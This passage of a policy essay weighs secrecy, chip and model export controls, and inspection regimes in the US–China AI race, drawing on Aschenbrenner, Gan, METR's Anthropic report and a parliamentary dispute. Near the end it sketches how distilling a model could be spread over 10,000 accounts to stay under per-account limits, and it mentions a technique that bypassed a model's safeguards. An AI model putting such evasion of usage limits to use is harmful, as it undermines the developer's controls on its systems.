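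The order did very little to keep the capability from China. It took Fable 5 off the market for less than three weeks, at a time when Chinese developers were about half a year behind. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model could already do what had caused the alarm. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it tested, so others could check its results.

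The government also gained a promise from Anthropic to give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff to help test them and report serious misuse quickly. Anthropic added a safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners as well.

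### Chips

American restrictions on chip sales to China have lasted since 2022, much longer than any American restriction on models. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. In November 2026 the Trump administration tightened chip restrictions in at least one respect, by limiting the renting of computing power abroad.

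Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. By 20 October 2026, their largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold in the abandoned rule. Some of that shortage might exist even without the restrictions, because American companies have more money to spend. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that the controls roughly tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories.

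One clear advantage of chip controls over secrecy is that American researchers can keep using the chips and reading about one another's work. The controls mainly hurt the companies that would have sold the chips, and would hurt the United States later if they lead China to build its own supply sooner.

### China's own restrictions

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and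 PV for export controls* (2026).

Other large models would need a licence if they passed any one of these thresholds:

- **Training compute** of at least 10²⁶ calculations, which no released Chinese model had reached by 20 October.
- **Size** of at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had reached this, including Kimi K3.
- **A place in the world's top ten** for performance, safety, usage, training efficiency or some other measure. Rankings disagree, so this could cover a lot of models.

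The licences would apply to weights, source code and unpublished training techniques. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, for models trained on "important data", so it is unclear how many models the final version would cover.

The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. These are large exceptions, because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. They also give a company a reason to publish its biggest model before the rule takes effect. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese firms trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. Beijing apparently does not want to give up those gains yet.

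The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The draft would also stop Chinese companies from taking their technology elsewhere. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need an export licence.

Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the 40 technologies in advance. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry is collecting information before it decides what to license. The draft has had no known effect on how fast others can build AI.

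### How much delay is worth the cost

Secrecy slows research at home because colleagues cannot talk freely, guards and checks take up time, and companies use compute to find methods that others already have. Gross found a similar effect in the wartime patent orders, where inventions kept secret longer led to fewer later inventions. A leader therefore has to weigh the delay it imposes on a follower against the progress it gives up.

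The constant-speed version of Gan's model makes this easy to work out. If both sides carry on at a steady pace, the gap between them settles at

gap = (leader's speed − speed of follower's own research) × average delay,

where the delay is how long the leader's advances take to reach the follower. Suppose the leader moves at speed 1, the follower's own research runs at 0.2, and the average delay is 7.5 months. The gap is then 0.8 × 7.5, or six months of the leader's work.

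Now suppose that secrecy slows the leader by 10 per cent, Aschenbrenner's illustrative figure, so its speed falls to 0.9. The table compares a restriction that adds half a month to the delay with one that adds six months. The last column describes a more self-reliant follower, whose own research runs at 0.6. This follower also starts six months behind, which requires an average delay of 15 months.

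| Restriction | Gap if follower's own research runs at 0.2 | Gap if it runs at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Adds half a month of delay | 5.6 months | 4.7 months |
| Adds six months of delay | 9.5 months | 6.3 months |

The short delay makes the leader worse off against both kinds of follower, because the leader gives up more progress than the follower loses. The long delay helps the leader a lot against a follower that depends on it, but hardly at all against one that does most of its own research. For the leader to break even, secrecy must add about one month of delay for the dependent follower and about five for the more independent one.

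A leader might not notice that the short delay had failed, because the dependent follower's lag would rise from 6.0 months to 6.2. The lag would rise even though the gap in capability had shrunk, because the leader would now take longer to make the same progress.

The benefit of a long delay also arrives slowly. Against the dependent follower, half of the improvement from 6.0 to 9.5 would take about nine months, while the leader's own research would slow immediately. A country that expects the decisive period to begin within a year should count only part of the gain.

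These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the 10 per cent or the extra delay. OpenAI hid its method for training o1, and DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model after 130 days. This suggests that hiding a method seldom adds six months if the company keeps selling the model, though it does not show how quickly DeepSeek would have done it with OpenAI's help. Keeping the model off the market might add more delay, but the company would lose the income that pays for the next one.

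A longer lead also does little for safety unless the leader uses the extra time to make its models safer. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to improve safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If every American company did the same while Chinese developers carried on at full speed, the delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. An extra month gained through secrecy would make up for most of such a pause, but it would not improve safety if the company used it to build a still more capable model.

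### What outsiders lose

The calculation leaves out people who need to know how AI is developing but do not build it. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, who runs the company's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

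The committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but saw no reason why a committee could not read it in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. He also wrote that White's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Byrne was right to distinguish confidential disclosure from publication. Showing a secret to a few legislators carries some risk of a leak, but much less than publishing it, and legislators cannot regulate the rate of progress if they have to take it on trust.

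METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. People who saw only released models could reasonably believe that progress had not sped up much, but thezvi notes that the unreleased models made the acceleration plain.

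In this case, hiding methods also hid progress. A Chinese official who reads METR's report learns that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, that it understated this in August, and that it has removed most of the explanation. The official might well conclude that the American lead is larger than it looks and still growing. In some of the game-theory models, this belief makes a follower more reckless, and in others it makes an agreement harder to reach.

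Restrictions need not stop companies from sharing what they learn about safety. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. A company can report such a weakness without explaining how it trained the model. It has a harder choice when a safety finding is also a training method. For example, training on people's ratings of answers made models better behaved and much more useful. A company that discovered something similar today would have a commercial reason to keep it secret.

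### Share, tighten, or guard only some things

People who agree that AI capabilities spread quickly draw opposite conclusions from it.

Keeping a method secret can be useful even if rivals will have it within months, because a few months can be enough to repair software before attackers have a better tool. Publication also helps everybody, not only the strongest rival. Aschenbrenner points out that governments try hard to keep nuclear weapons from rogue states, even though those states would still have far smaller arsenals. Some think secrecy is futile when rivals will soon catch up, because the leader gains little while its own researchers, the public and foreign governments all lose.

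Aschenbrenner thinks that every month counts and that the United States should lock down its laboratories. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, for example by pausing development for six months of safety research, whereas a lead of one or two months would mean a headlong race. In 2024 he thought that America's algorithmic secrets could soon be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the rate used earlier, that would be a lead of 11 to 22 months.

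He also believes that companies can keep such secrets. Thousands of people had access to them in 2024, but he estimates that only dozens at each company need to know how a particular breakthrough works. Each company could vet and monitor those people. Trading firms such as Jane Street already protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how much graphite absorbs neutrons, found that it would work in a reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same measurement but got it wrong. He had no published figure to check his result against, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German bomb. It certainly hurt the German project, though that project was also far smaller than the American one. Secrecy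 worked because the Germans had made a mistake and could not see that the American reactor worked. A Chinese AI developer, by contrast, can test the leading American models for itself and knows which approaches have succeeded.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would leak its key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese developers did learn to train reasoning models within that time, but the public evidence suggests they relied more on published research, distillation and their own experiments than on spies. Aschenbrenner also expected American firms to pull far ahead if they kept their secrets. They have not pulled far ahead, and it is impossible to tell whether they leaked the secrets or the secrets were worth less than he thought.

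The remaining option is to guard weights and chips and let ideas spread. It follows from RAND's observation that insights are much harder to contain, and from the evidence that most of the American lead comes from compute. Weights are also becoming more valuable to a thief. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China, but that stealing a model able to do AI research could wipe out the American lead. If AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, a stolen copy of its best internal model would already speed up the thief's research, although the thief would need many chips to benefit fully.

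On present evidence this is the best of the three, with one exception taken from Aschenbrenner. A company loses little by restricting the exact details of a new training method to the people who use them, at least for the first few months. Trying to hide the general idea is much less useful, because rivals will learn it from the product, from employees who change jobs or from their own research, and the attempt keeps domestic researchers from building on it.

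### Why companies protect the wrong things

A company that suffers a theft bears only part of the loss. Suppose that losing its best model would cost the United States $100 billion in lost advantage, of which the company itself would lose $10 billion. Better security would cost $3 billion and reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The company would save an expected $1 billion, so it would not buy the security. The country would save $10 billion and should want it bought. (These figures are invented.)

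Competition makes this worse. Aschenbrenner calls it a tragedy of the commons, because a company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown to improve security loses customers to those that do not, even though the country would be safer if they all accepted it. One company's effort may also be wasted if its rivals have almost equally good models, because a spy will steal from whichever company has the weakest protection.

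Aschenbrenner defends the slowdown from tighter security by arguing that America is better off keeping an advantage that grows at 90 per cent speed than having everything stolen immediately. This comparison overstates the case for security, because China has been getting the capabilities after about half a year. The argument still holds if security adds enough to that delay.

Firms can neglect quite basic security. Linwei Ding, the engineer who stole Google's files, got them out by pasting them into the Notes program on his work laptop and converting them to PDFs, according to his indictment. Google probably still had better security than its rivals.

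Governments could correct the incentive by paying for security, or by requiring a minimum level of it from every frontier developer so that complying puts none at a disadvantage. They may also have to provide the security themselves. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner consulted thought that even after a private crash effort, China could probably steal the model weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

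But companies have strong commercial reasons to hide their methods from competitors, and Anthropic's redactions hid those methods from Parliament as well. A company left to itself will therefore tend to tell the public too little and protect itself too weakly against spies. If a government simply asks for more secrecy, companies may redact more of their reports without improving their security.

Selling access also limits what a company can protect, because any answer useful to a paying customer can also be used to train another model. The company can limit how much each account may ask, but distilling DeepSeek's R1 took only about 4 billion tokens. Spread over 10,000 accounts, that is 400,000 tokens each, which might look like ordinary use by programmers. A stricter limit would frustrate real programmers before it stopped distillation.

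The company also can't easily tell who its customers are, which is why Anthropic shut Fable 5 down for everyone in June. A developer that demanded identity documents from all its users would lose some of them to competitors that did not, so this requirement would also work better as a rule for the whole industry. Resellers with real American customers would still be hard to catch.

### The openness that an agreement needs

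Coe and Vaynman, the political scientists whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because each state must see enough of the other's programme to verify compliance, but what it sees may also help it gain a military advantage. If inspectors learn where missiles are in order to count them, their government also learns where to aim. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals cheating without revealing too much else. For many weapons there may be no such level, in which case both states keep arming even though they would prefer a deal.

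In AI, the secrets that inspections put at risk depend on what the inspectors have to check. To confirm a complete halt, they could check whether large data centres were drawing power and running their chips. This would reveal little about anyone's methods. It would reveal the data centres' locations, but sites that large are too big to hide from a foreign government anyway. Inspectors could still miss a small, concealed data centre.

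A limit on the speed of progress is much harder to check than a halt. Amodei's proposal would let companies continue at an agreed pace, so inspectors would have to know how good the unreleased models are and how fast they are improving. METR has tried something close to this at Anthropic. It needed about eleven weeks, internal data and interviews, and estimated that the rate of progress was 1.3 to three times the earlier rate. The evidence for the estimate was largely information that Anthropic thought would speed up its competitors.

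METR's visit also suggests a possible solution, in which an inspector sees everything but publishes only the conclusion. This works only if the other side trusts the inspector. Anthropic chose METR, and a parliamentary committee in a friendly country still wanted more than METR's word. China would be unlikely to trust a Californian non-profit, and the United States would be just as unlikely to trust a Chinese one. Inspectors from both countries could work together, but the Chinese inspectors would then have to see American training methods, when the June order would have barred them from even using Fable 5.

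The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore a more serious obstacle to pacing than to a halt. Engineers might reduce it by building devices that measure how much computing a chip has done without revealing what it computed. Such devices would suit a cap on training compute, but they would not detect a better method that gets more capability from the same chips. A follower willing to reveal its own secrets would lose less from inspection than the leader, so the leader may be the one that refuses. China's leading firms have already published weights and papers that reveal much of what an inspector would find.
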